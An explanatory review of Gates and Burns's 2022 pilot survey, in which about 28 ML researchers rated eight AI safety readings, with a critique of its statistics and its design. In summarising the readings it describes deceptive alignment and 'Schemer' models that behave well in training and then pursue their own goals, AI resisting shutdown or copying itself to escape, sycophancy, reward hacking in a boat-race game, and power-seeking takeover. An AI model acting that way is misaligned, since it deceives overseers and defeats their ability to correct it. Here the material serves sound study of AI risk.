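# Gates and Burns's study of which AI safety readings machine learning researchers find compelling

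## Where the study came from and how the survey was run

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, reports a small pilot study of how machine learning researchers respond to introductory material about the risks of AI. Gates and Burns gave about 28 researchers eight short pieces to read or watch and had them rate each one. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for their own field to philosophical ones, and Gates and Burns concluded that material effective altruists like may not work well on this audience.

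Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The ML researchers in the study had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's main conferences, in 2021. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, and here it mostly concerns large-scale harm from systems much more capable than those of 2022. One part of it is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. The most serious worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruists (EAs) belong to a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and argument, and many of them prioritize AI risk over other causes. Some try to interest ML researchers in AI safety, which they call outreach or field-building.

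Three of the eight pieces were recorded talks, but Gates and Burns call them all readings. A rating is an answer on a scale from 1 to 7, which survey researchers call a Likert scale. Ratings differ from persuasion, which is a measured change in what someone believes or does, because a researcher can love an essay without changing either.

### The authors

In 2022 Gates was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. They had completed a PhD in neuroscience at Berkeley the year before, working on computational models of how people collaborate, according to Stanford University's profile *Vael Gates*. They therefore approached ML researchers more as someone who studies human thinking than as a colleague. Gates has since founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports ML researchers interested in AI safety, and has been Head of Content at the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI's page *Vael Gates* now also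 includes the name Humans in Control.

Burns was a second-year PhD student in ML at Berkeley. He worked there with Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein on making language models honest, according to the introduction to the interview *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*. He later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, then replaced him within days. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Congressman Khanna (2026) put his tenure at four days, while Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still being onboarded.

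Gates and Burns both had ties to the readings they tested. Steinhardt wrote the reading that ranked first, and one of the next two was a talk by Gates about the earlier series of interviews that led to the survey.

### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Gates talked one-on-one with 97 AI researchers about their hopes and fears for AI. Gates found 92 of them through the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML listings, and the other five were experts recommended informally. Gates contacted researchers by cold email and offered to pay them. The email described a study of how productive, active researchers perceive AI, without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied. The low response rate tilted the sample towards sociable people with time to spare and people who wanted the money. The percentages below describe researchers who agreed to talk and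 may not hold for the whole field.

Gates worked from a rough script that left room to follow up on answers. Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, humanity would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gates did not define the term precisely in the interviews, but it roughly means a system as capable as people in all areas. Gates then presented two arguments to each researcher and asked for a reaction.

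One was the alignment argument, that a highly intelligent system will not optimise exactly what its designers intended and that this is dangerous. Designers have to specify a goal or train one in, and a capable system may pursue a goal that differs from the one they had in mind. The other argument was about instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps achieve something else. A highly intelligent system will usually get further with whatever goal it has if nobody switches it off or restrains it, so it has reason to prevent both, even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

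Researchers were divided on both the alignment argument and the argument from incentives. Some who rejected the alignment argument thought ordinary AI development would solve such problems along the way, or that developers would test systems and catch the faults before release. Others answered that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common replies to the argument from incentives were that designers would not choose a training objective that produced such behaviour, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals.

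The researchers agreed more about AGI itself. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that humanity would eventually reach it, and 22% said that it never would. Those who expected AGI disagreed widely about when it would arrive. Of these, 32% said within 50 years, 40% said between 50 and 200 years, 18% said longer than that, and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The question matters for outreach because researchers who accepted either risk argument were quite likely to expect AGI as well. Those who expected AGI were less likely to accept the arguments, and many did not.

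Of the published researchers interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some capacity, but only 41% had heard of alignment, the central term of the field Gates wanted them to consider. Gates asked some of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. That share probably overstates interest among all the interviewees, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had already dismissed AGI or the two arguments.

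The interviews also served partly as outreach, since about half of the interviewees who answered a follow-up email months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. But interviewing was slow, and Gates found it tiring.

### The Field Building Hub

In July 2022 Gates set up the AI Safety Field Building Hub to do more of this. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (Gates, 2022) offered projects, mentorship and pay to people who wanted to work on outreach, because newcomers to safety research already had many such programmes but newcomers to field-building had hardly any. Gates aimed the Hub at working researchers rather than students. Gates thought that alignment most lacked very talented people at PhD level and above, and that such people seldom change careers unless their field rewards the move with jobs and prestige. Outreach therefore had to change opinion across the whole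 field as well as persuade a few recruits. Gates also warned that clumsy outreach to researchers could do more damage than clumsy outreach to students.

One project on the list was to send AI researchers the existing arguments about AI risk and ask for a critique. This became the outreach survey, which measured researchers' opinions of the arguments while taking them through a short course in AI safety. Gates liked the format because a survey can go to hundreds of people, whereas each interview takes a trained interviewer an hour. The survey would also serve as an introduction for researchers who had never heard of alignment. Gates (2023), in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, mentions preparations for larger runs and an interest in adapting an improved version for China.

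The money came largely from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Stanford, the Long-Term Future Fund (an EA grant-maker) and two anonymous donors also contributed. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and on 12 November Gates stopped hiring because of "the new funding situation". The Hub finished its existing projects before it closed early in 2023. The survey stayed small partly because of the pilot's results and partly for lack of money. Gates wrote in the retrospective that they would probably have begun scaling up "if our pilot had gone better and funding had remained", and that they wanted a better ratio of interested to irritated participants first.

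### The survey, step by step

Gates and Burns cut a long list of possible readings down to eight, choosing short pieces that they thought EAs, ML researchers and field-builders considered good. They deliberately favoured pieces aimed at ML researchers but included some other kinds for comparison. The eight readings are therefore hand-picked, and there are only a few examples of each kind of writing.

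Next they randomly selected researchers who had papers at the three conferences in 2021 and offered to pay them to take part. Because participation was voluntary, those who agreed to spend about five hours on AI safety may well differ from their colleagues. Twenty-eight people completed the survey, and a few more completed part of it, so some readings have 29 or 30 ratings.

Gates and Burns had every participant go through all eight readings. Giving each reading to a separate group would have taken some 240 people to get the same number of ratings. Using the same people throughout also means that a harsh rater is harsh on every reading, so differences in temperament do not favour one reading over another. The drawback is that people judge each reading in light of those they have already seen. Everyone went through the readings in the same order, in seven timed blocks.

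| Block | Subject | Author or speaker | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concise overview (two readings) | Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley; Sam Bowman, language researcher at New York University | 30 |
| 2 | Styles of thinking about future AI | Jacob Steinhardt, ML professor at Berkeley | 30 |
| 3 | In-depth case that highly advanced AI is a serious risk | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | 30 |
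| 4 | How deep learning models could become misaligned | Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Philanthropy | 30 |
| 5 | Research directions in alignment | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 30 |
| 6 | What ML researchers think about these issues | Vael Gates | 45 |
| 7 | Common misconceptions | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | 15 |

Because all participants got the readings in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of a reading from the effect of its position. Participants reached Steinhardt after half an hour of overview and Schulman after more than three hours of material. They also read Carlsmith's case for catastrophe before Cotra's, and a commenter on the study pointed out that reading Carlsmith first or last could change how people rated the rest. Shuffling the order for each participant would have spread such effects evenly across the readings, but it would also have broken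 up the sequence, which Gates and Burns had arranged as a course, from overview to detail.

The blocks add up to three and a half hours, and the rest of the five hours was for other parts of the survey. Gates and Burns trimmed several items to fit. For example, they assigned only the introduction and first three posts of Steinhardt's series and let people skip Cotra's primer on deep learning. Even so, the assigned part of Carlsmith's talk runs for 37 minutes in a 30-minute block, and the assigned part of Gates's talk runs for 48 minutes in a 45-minute block. Participants could read a transcript instead wherever one existed, and Gates assumed that most of those who watched did so at faster than normal speed. There are no viewing records to show who finished. The ratings also don't separate those who watched from those who read, so the speaker's delivery may have affected a talk's score.

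The packet also included three pages of projections about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, but participants did not rate these pages.

The readings kept their authors' names, so a participant who recognised Russell or Schulman knew whose argument it was. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and participants had exchanged emails with Gates, who had not yet paid them when they rated Gates's talk. Participants could also easily guess that both organisers supported AI safety work. Gates doubted that any of this affected the scores much, because participants seemed quite willing to criticise in their written comments.

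For each reading the participants answered three questions on the seven-point scale:

- "Overall, how much did you like this content?", from "I hated it" (1) through neutral (4) to "I loved it" (7).
- "Overall, how much do you agree or disagree with this content?", from "Strongly disagree" (1) to "Strongly agree" (7), with 4 for neither.
- "How informative was this content?", from "Extremely noninformative" (1) through neutral (4) to "Extremely informative" (7).

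Gates and Burns combined the three questions into one overall preference ranking, though they measure different things. A researcher can agree with an essay because it contains nothing new, or learn a lot from one that seems wrong. None of the three questions covers whether the reading changed the researcher's mind.

Participants also wrote about each reading in their own words, and one commenter put these answers at 60 pages. Gates and Burns released them, without names, together with the full ratings. Their much shorter write-up gives the rankings and a one-sentence list of recurring criticisms, but no statistical tests. It covers only part of a pilot that was originally planned to be longer and include more readings.

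The result did not surprise Gates and Burns. They say in a footnote that they had expected more technical readings to appeal more to ML researchers, and point to earlier outreach with similar themes, including conversations with academics that Marius Hobbhahn, another EA, had written up. Gates added in the discussion that the survey would have looked different if its main purpose had been to give EAs new information.

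## The eight readings and how researchers rated them

### The Engineering and Philosophy approaches

Steinhardt's series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), ranked first, and its introduction offers a useful way to describe the other seven readings. There, Steinhardt names two approaches to the risks of future ML systems, Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start with existing systems and rely on data to look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that will probably get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and they take thought experiments seriously even when no current system could behave that way. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

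Both camps think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a problem and will become a bigger one. The Engineering camp bases this view on cases like Facebook's recommender system, while the Philosophy camp bases it on conceptual arguments and sees a possible threat to humanity's existence. The camps differ more sharply over systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, as self-driving cars do. The Philosophy camp tends to expect that more training data will fix most such failures, and worries instead about situations where humans could not supply the right data even in principle.

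Steinhardt estimated that the typical ML researcher has about 0% sympathy for Philosophy. If that is even roughly right, a philosophical reading starts at a heavy disadvantage with these researchers.

Gates and Burns chose the readings informally, relying on intuitions that Gates described as shared among EAs, ML researchers and field-builders. They preferred short pieces, so they included a talk by Carlsmith instead of the much longer report behind it. Five of the eight authors were AI researchers (Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman, Russell and Christiano). Gates and Burns published no scores for how technical or philosophical each reading was, so anyone sorting them that way has to go by their content.

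### The five that researchers preferred

Steinhardt wrote for other ML researchers and leaned towards Engineering, but most of the assigned part argues for taking Philosophy more seriously, beginning with evidence from ML itself. In *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do that. In another example, called "grokking", researchers trained networks on small logic and maths problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks got every training example right and almost every new one wrong. At around 100,000 steps, their scores on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. If abilities can appear like this, extrapolating from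 current systems is a poor way to predict future ones.

In the second post, Steinhardt recommends instead comparing future systems with current ML systems, humans, and an imaginary perfect optimiser together. The perfect optimiser, which is the Philosophy camp's contribution, is useful because it differs so much from the other two, though it leaves out most of what researchers know about real neural networks. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, a follow-up that participants did not have to read, Steinhardt gave current ML a weight of 4 and thought experiments a weight of 2.

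The third post, *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, applies this to a scenario called deceptive alignment. Suppose designers train a model to maximise a reward R, but the model already has a different goal, maximising r. Training adjusts the model whenever its output falls short of the best available R. A model that optimises only for the present step pursues r immediately, and training changes it. But a model that optimises for the distant future does better by producing exactly what the designers want at every training step. Nobody watching the training would see anything wrong, and training has nothing to correct, so the model keeps its original goal and can pursue r once the designers deploy it. If training lasts a thousand steps and deployment a million, the model loses very little r by waiting.

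Steinhardt at first found this argument "pretty crazy and implausible", mainly because ML systems were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own situation. That objection weakened because both abilities could emerge with scale, but Steinhardt still had other doubts. A model that really shares the designers' goal does just as well in training, and the argument doesn't establish which kind of model training will produce. A model will also probably learn what its designers reward before it can plan far ahead. Most agents, including humans, don't maximise any explicit reward, and complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong. Steinhardt concluded that something roughly like the story could still happen, and listed research to address it, such as examining models' internal workings and testing whether larger models fail more often in unfamiliar conditions.

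The post closes with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 and no supervision it would kill everyone nearby. Fermi knew where the threshold was and had control rods ready, but Steinhardt writes that AI researchers have neither the theory nor the measurements to locate such thresholds.

Steinhardt's assigned posts mention existential risk only as something the Philosophy camp believes in. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* complained that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. The complaint is fair about existential risk but less so about alignment, since the third post is almost entirely about alignment.

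Gates's talk is far blunter. Gates (2022) gave it at a Stanford seminar, with computer science researchers as the main audience, and defined existential risk as "the death of all humanity". The first 23 minutes set out the alignment problem and the argument from instrumental incentives that Gates had also put to interviewees. Gates illustrated the alignment problem with a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded an AI for points. The AI found a corner of the course where it could circle and collect bonuses indefinitely instead of racing. Gates then argued that a much more capable system with a faulty goal would resist being switched off, so its designers might get only one chance to get the goal right. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as people step on ants that are in their way.

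Gates also cited a 2016 survey of ML researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The rest of the assigned part covers interim results from 86 of the interviews, including the researchers' objections and Gates's replies to many of them. Some interviewees said that humans could simply turn off a dangerous AI, and Gates replied that it might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. Gates did agree that if AGI were 300 years away, it would make sense to wait before getting really worried.

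Bowman's *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022) is for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Bowman published it while setting up an alignment research group at New York University. He starts with facts NLP researchers could check for themselves. Models had reached human scores on most of the tests the field took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and GPT-3 had useful abilities its designers had not planned. Bowman argues that another decade or so of progress at that pace could plausibly bring human-like performance on most aspects of language, reasoning and planning.

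Bowman then asks what people would do with such systems. A government could assign the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence agent to every citizen. Companies could hand over professional work on a large scale, which would concentrate wealth and power among the systems' owners. People would also let AI pursue long-range goals, and Bowman uses a marketing example to introduce the argument from instrumental incentives. A system that did everything possible to make a product profitable would have reason to coerce customers and overpower regulators.

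The next step in the argument is that ordinary testing might miss the problem. Suppose developers reward a model for telling the truth, as far as they can judge it. A model with little understanding of its situation may just learn to try to tell the truth, while one that understands its developers well may learn to say whatever they believe. Both get the same reward. Bowman thinks the danger strictly requires only that systems are competent enough and that people can't reliably check the systems' reasoning.

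Bowman does not want to stop AI research and tells readers that many open problems in alignment look like NLP problems. He also asks whether all this is really about effective altruism, and answers "a little, but not really". The post mentions catastrophe and Stuart Russell's comparison of humanity's possible future with the position of chimpanzees today, but never uses the phrase "existential risk".

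Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) is a dialogue between an advocate of alignment research and a sceptic, drawn largely from conversations with ML researchers outside the field. The two debate whether alignment will solve itself as models get smarter and whether alignment research differs from ordinary work to improve models.

Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) is a short comment for the online magazine Edge. Russell argues that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions but have the wrong objective, whether or not they are conscious. An optimiser will often push anything its objective leaves out to an extreme, which is serious if people care about that thing. Russell writes openly about risk to humanity. "Moonshine" is what Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the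 nuclear chain reaction.

### The three at the bottom

Gates and Burns describe the readings by three authors, Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, as popular among EAs. Christiano's *Current work in AI Alignment* (2019), a talk from an effective altruism conference, divides the work of making AI go well into smaller problems. It separates building a system that tries to do what people want from making that system competent. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, but having an AI researcher as its author did not put the talk near the top of the ratings.

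Cotra (2021) wrote *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* for the general readers of Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. The essay opens with an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are Saints, who really want to help. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child can ask about strategy but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A trial period doesn't help much, because a clever Schemer will behave well until the job is secure. Developers are in the child's position because they judge a model mainly by its behaviour and can't see much of what goes on inside.

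Cotra then applies this to deep learning, where training finds a model that scores well, but there are usually several ways to score well. If every example of an invented object called a "thneeb" is red, a network may learn to recognise redness when its designers had shape in mind. The designers could not detect this from its training scores. A Sycophant arises when a powerful model learns to pursue approval itself. A Sycophant working as a financial adviser might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

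The route to a Schemer has three steps, which Cotra illustrates with a model that designs drugs:

1. Early in training, understanding chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs. The model comes to want that understanding for its own sake.
2. It learns enough about the world to realise that it is a model in training and that its developers want helpful drugs.
3. It works out that developers will change its goal if they notice it. It therefore acts like a Saint until they release it, and then goes after the secrets of physics, by force if necessary.

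Cotra's story is nearly the same as the one about deceptive alignment in Steinhardt's third post, which participants had already read. Steinhardt presents it as an unrealistic thought experiment and then critiques it. Cotra tells it as a concrete narrative and leaves the doubts for a later section on what optimists and pessimists disagree about, such as whether models will have long-term goals at all and whether developers will get to practise on milder versions of the problem. Cotra describes their own view as unstable but closer to the pessimists'. The essay mentions extinction as one view among several and warns that AI systems could end up making society's most important decisions.

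EAs liked the essay. One reader commenting on the EA Forum copy called it the best post on Cold Takes so far, and that reader and another said they would send people to it. 80,000 Hours also lists it among Cotra's widely read articles in the introduction to its podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*.

Carlsmith's talk came last. It addresses existential risk from the outset. Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, tells a Harvard EA group in the opening remarks that the subject is the basic case for worrying about it. (Gates and Burns date the talk to 2021, the year of the written report it summarises, but Carlsmith gave it in March 2022.) Rohin Shah's summary of the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) describes the argument as a set of claims that must all be true. The report puts a probability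 on each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their place in the world (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
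5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*. Readers can easily find the step they disagree with and recalculate the total. For example, giving step 3 a 4% chance instead of 40% lowers the total to about 0.5%. But the probabilities are Carlsmith's judgements, not experimental results, so ML researchers who want data will find little here.

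### The rankings

The table gives each reading's place in the four orders that Gates and Burns published. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Reading | Combined | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2= | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman | 2= | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | 4= | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | 4= | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | 6 | 6= | not given | 4= |
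| Cotra | 7 | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Steinhardt came first on every question. The orders below first place are approximate. Gates and Burns say only that the ratings "roughly followed" them, and don't explain how close two readings had to be to count as tied. They left Christiano out of the agreement order without giving a reason. They also don't give any weights for combining the three questions into an overall order. For example, Gates's talk did at least as well as Bowman's post on all three questions, but the two tie overall.

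Researchers found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's pieces, though they agreed with it less. Carlsmith's talk came last or joint last on every measure.

The discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives average liking scores for only the top two, 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, on a scale where 4 is neutral. The gap is small, and the next section covers whether it could be chance. We can't tell from the published rankings whether researchers disliked Carlsmith's talk or just liked it less than the others.

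### The written criticisms

Gates and Burns list several recurring complaints from the written answers. Researchers disliked philosophical approaches and thought that some of the material focused too much on existential risk or fear. They wanted realistic material with empirical evidence instead of speculation, and they wanted to hear from AI researchers. The list doesn't include how many people made each complaint or which readings they had in mind.

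Carlsmith's talk fits nearly all of these complaints, and Cotra's essay fits most of them. The complaints explain the top ratings less well. Steinhardt's reading came first even though it defends thought experiments at length. Gates's talk came second on liking, although Gates was not an AI researcher and spoke about human extinction more plainly than Bowman or Steinhardt. This may be because Gates spent half the talk on what AI researchers had said, which is close to what participants were asking for.

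The ranking follows the readings' intended audience more closely than their subject. Steinhardt, Gates and Bowman addressed researchers, while Christiano and Carlsmith spoke to effective altruists and Cotra wrote for general readers. But the readings also differed in author, length and position in the survey, so audience may not explain the ranking.

One commenter who skimmed the answers had the impression that many participants already knew the basic arguments for AI safety but didn't accept them, often without fully explaining why.

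## Judging whether the ratings show persuasion

### Could the differences be chance?

A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* tested the gap on liking between Steinhardt's posts (5.7) and Gates's talk (5.4), which had about 29 ratings each. Each average had a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly how far it would typically move from one random sample of researchers to another. The commenter treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from separate groups and divided the gap by its standard error:

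t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.06

If researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about 29% of the time (p = 0.29). By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant only when p is below 0.05.

In fact the same people rated both readings, so the right test is a paired one, which uses the difference between each person's two scores and so cancels out how harsh or generous that person is. How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

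t = 0.3 / √(0.2² + 0.2² − 2r × 0.2 × 0.2)

If r is 0.5, t is 1.5 and p is about 0.15, but if r is 0.8, t is 2.4 and p is about 0.025. So the difference between the same two averages could be statistically significant or not at the usual threshold, depending on r. Gates and Burns didn't report r, but anyone could calculate it from the raw scores they released.

Eight readings make 28 pairs, so even if researchers liked all eight equally, one or two pairs on average would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 28, lowering it to about 0.0018. If r is 0.5 and the other readings' scores are about as spread out as these two, a gap must then be about 0.7 points to be significant. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith may well be that large, but most gaps between neighbours in the ranking probably aren't.

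Gates looked into an analysis of variance, which compares many averages at once, but couldn't work out how to handle three scores per person for each reading. The commenter suggested averaging the three, which would work if the aim is one overall ranking.

### Author, order and subject

Even a gap too big for chance could have come from something other than writing style. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that the authors' names explained many of the written complaints. He thought readers call a stranger's claim speculative or philosophical when they would find it insightful from someone they respect. He proposed repeating the survey with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay, for example, would appear under the name of a prominent ML researcher.

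Gates agreed that status seemed important, but pointed out that Gates's own talk had done surprisingly well for a talk by someone who wasn't an AI researcher. Gates also doubted that they would have the time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

There is good evidence that authors' names can matter this much. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review the same paper, varying which author was named, if any. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only a prominent researcher's name, 48% who saw no name, and 65% who saw only a little-known author's name. Refereeing a paper isn't the same as rating an introductory essay, but an effect even a third of that size could reorder several of the eight readings.

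The order of the readings may have affected their ratings. The three lowest-rated readings came one after another, in blocks 3, 4 and 5. Fatigue alone can't explain this, because Gates and Schulman came later and did better. But Carlsmith's talk, the first of the three, could have put people off the next two. Cotra ranked one place above Carlsmith, and Christiano one place above Cotra, which fits an effect that faded. Researchers may also have liked these three readings least whatever the order.

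A smaller concern is that respondents may have felt awkward rating a talk by Gates, who was running the survey. Politeness would mostly have raised that talk's score, and leaving it out doesn't change the order of the other seven readings. Gates also skimmed the written comments on the talk and found that they focused on content, much like the comments on the other readings.

The hardest problem to fix is that the readings differ in what they claim as well as in how they are written. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, thought Steinhardt's posts might have done well because they argue for nothing controversial. Kwa, who had only skimmed the video of Gates's talk, guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched the talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and hear the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. A different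 commenter pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk in it could have won the contest.

The next step depends on why researchers disliked Carlsmith's talk. If it was because the talk was philosophical, someone could rewrite the argument in technical terms. If it was because they don't believe AI could wipe out humanity, a rewrite would lose its appeal as soon as it reached that conclusion. Gates accepted that the readings differed in content as well as presentation, and said there were no data on what researchers think after seeing different kinds of content.

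Some commenters defended the gentle approach, arguing that posts that fit a researcher's existing views might start them thinking about alignment, and that a few months later they might be more open to arguments about existential risk, or even come up with them independently. That could be true, but we can't tell from ratings collected on the day.

### Whether people are persuaded by what they like

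One commenter suggested asking how much each reading had changed the participant's mind, perhaps instead of the question about agreement. AI Impacts' poll of the American public, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, shows why this change could matter. About 570 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or disempowerment. They then each read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

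One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third most compelling and the third worst at raising people's estimates. An argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising them.

The poll was informal, and AI Impacts warned that it had involved no careful analysis. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, so the movement may be largely noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Presentation also had large effects. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. If an argument about music can score well as a case for AI risk, a high rating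 is weak evidence that a reading supports its conclusion well.

People who test advertisements have a long-running dispute about the same thing. Individuals who rate a message as persuasive do tend to be the ones it affects, but this doesn't guarantee that the best-rated message has the most effect. Suppose two essays have two readers each:

| Essay | Reader | Rating | Rise in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
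| A | 1 | 7 | 4 points |
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 points |
| B | 3 | 6 | 6 points |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 points |

For each essay, the reader who liked it more also changed their view more, and ratings and changes in view are positively correlated across all four readers. Yet essay A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and the smaller average effect (3 points against 5), so someone choosing by ratings would pick the less persuasive essay.

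Ratings can still be a useful guide to persuasion for some messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a randomised study by Ma and colleagues, who showed people advertisements against vaping and followed them over time. The advertisements that people rated more persuasive at the start left them less susceptible to vaping much later. But those participants rated persuasiveness itself, while Gates and Burns asked about liking, agreement and information, which are less direct measures of persuasion.

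### What the survey left behind

Gates judged how participants felt about alignment after they finished. According to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, two of the 28 seemed highly interested, another six seemed pretty interested, and two seemed actively aggravated, a ratio Gates called "not great".

With only 28 people, the percentages are imprecise. Eight out of 28 is 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 47%. Two of the 28 were aggravated, which is 7%, with an interval from about 2% to 23%.

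These figures also don't show that the readings caused the interest or the annoyance. The study had no baseline measure of participants' interest and no control group that spent five hours on something else. Some of the eight interested participants may have signed up because they were already curious. Gates, who wanted people to become interested, judged whether they had and published no criteria for that judgement. Because every participant went through all eight readings, the results can't show whether any change came from a particular one, such as Steinhardt's posts or Carlsmith's talk.

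Gates's standard for success was the number of people who took up alignment research and otherwise wouldn't have, which is a stricter test than interest. Gates made no formal attempt to estimate that number.

### Field's experiment with 111 experts

The closest thing to a proper test on this audience is a survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academic researchers and 9% worked on AI safety. Survey software gave each of them one of four short passages at random:

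- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which was also among the eight readings.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mainly about other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It didn't mention AGI or existential risk, and served as the control.

Before and after reading, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field drew the statements from common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. Participants also said whether they found the passage plausible and convincing.

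Russell's passage did best on that last question. Beliefs shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. Field thinks this is because experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text doesn't change. In Field's view, some experts see AI as a controllable tool and others see it as an uncontrollable agent.

That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each of the four passages. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and will often miss smaller ones. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 0.85 standard deviations is a full point on the five-point scale. Very few passages that take under five minutes to read would move experts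 that far. Using each person's earlier answers would make the comparison more sensitive, but even if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the detectable difference would be about half a standard deviation. The reactions of the 24 people who dropped out are also missing, and a passage could have annoyed some of them.

So Field's result fits researchers approving of a reading without changing their minds, but it also fits a modest effect that the experiment missed. The result is also weak evidence about how technical writing compares with philosophical writing, because Field didn't choose the passages to differ in that way.

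Field is also an example of how the pilot is now seen as stronger evidence than it is. The introduction describes Gates's interviews with around 100 experts and credits those interviews with the finding that ML researchers prefer technical material written by their peers, but the finding comes from the survey of 28 people.

### Larger tests on other audiences

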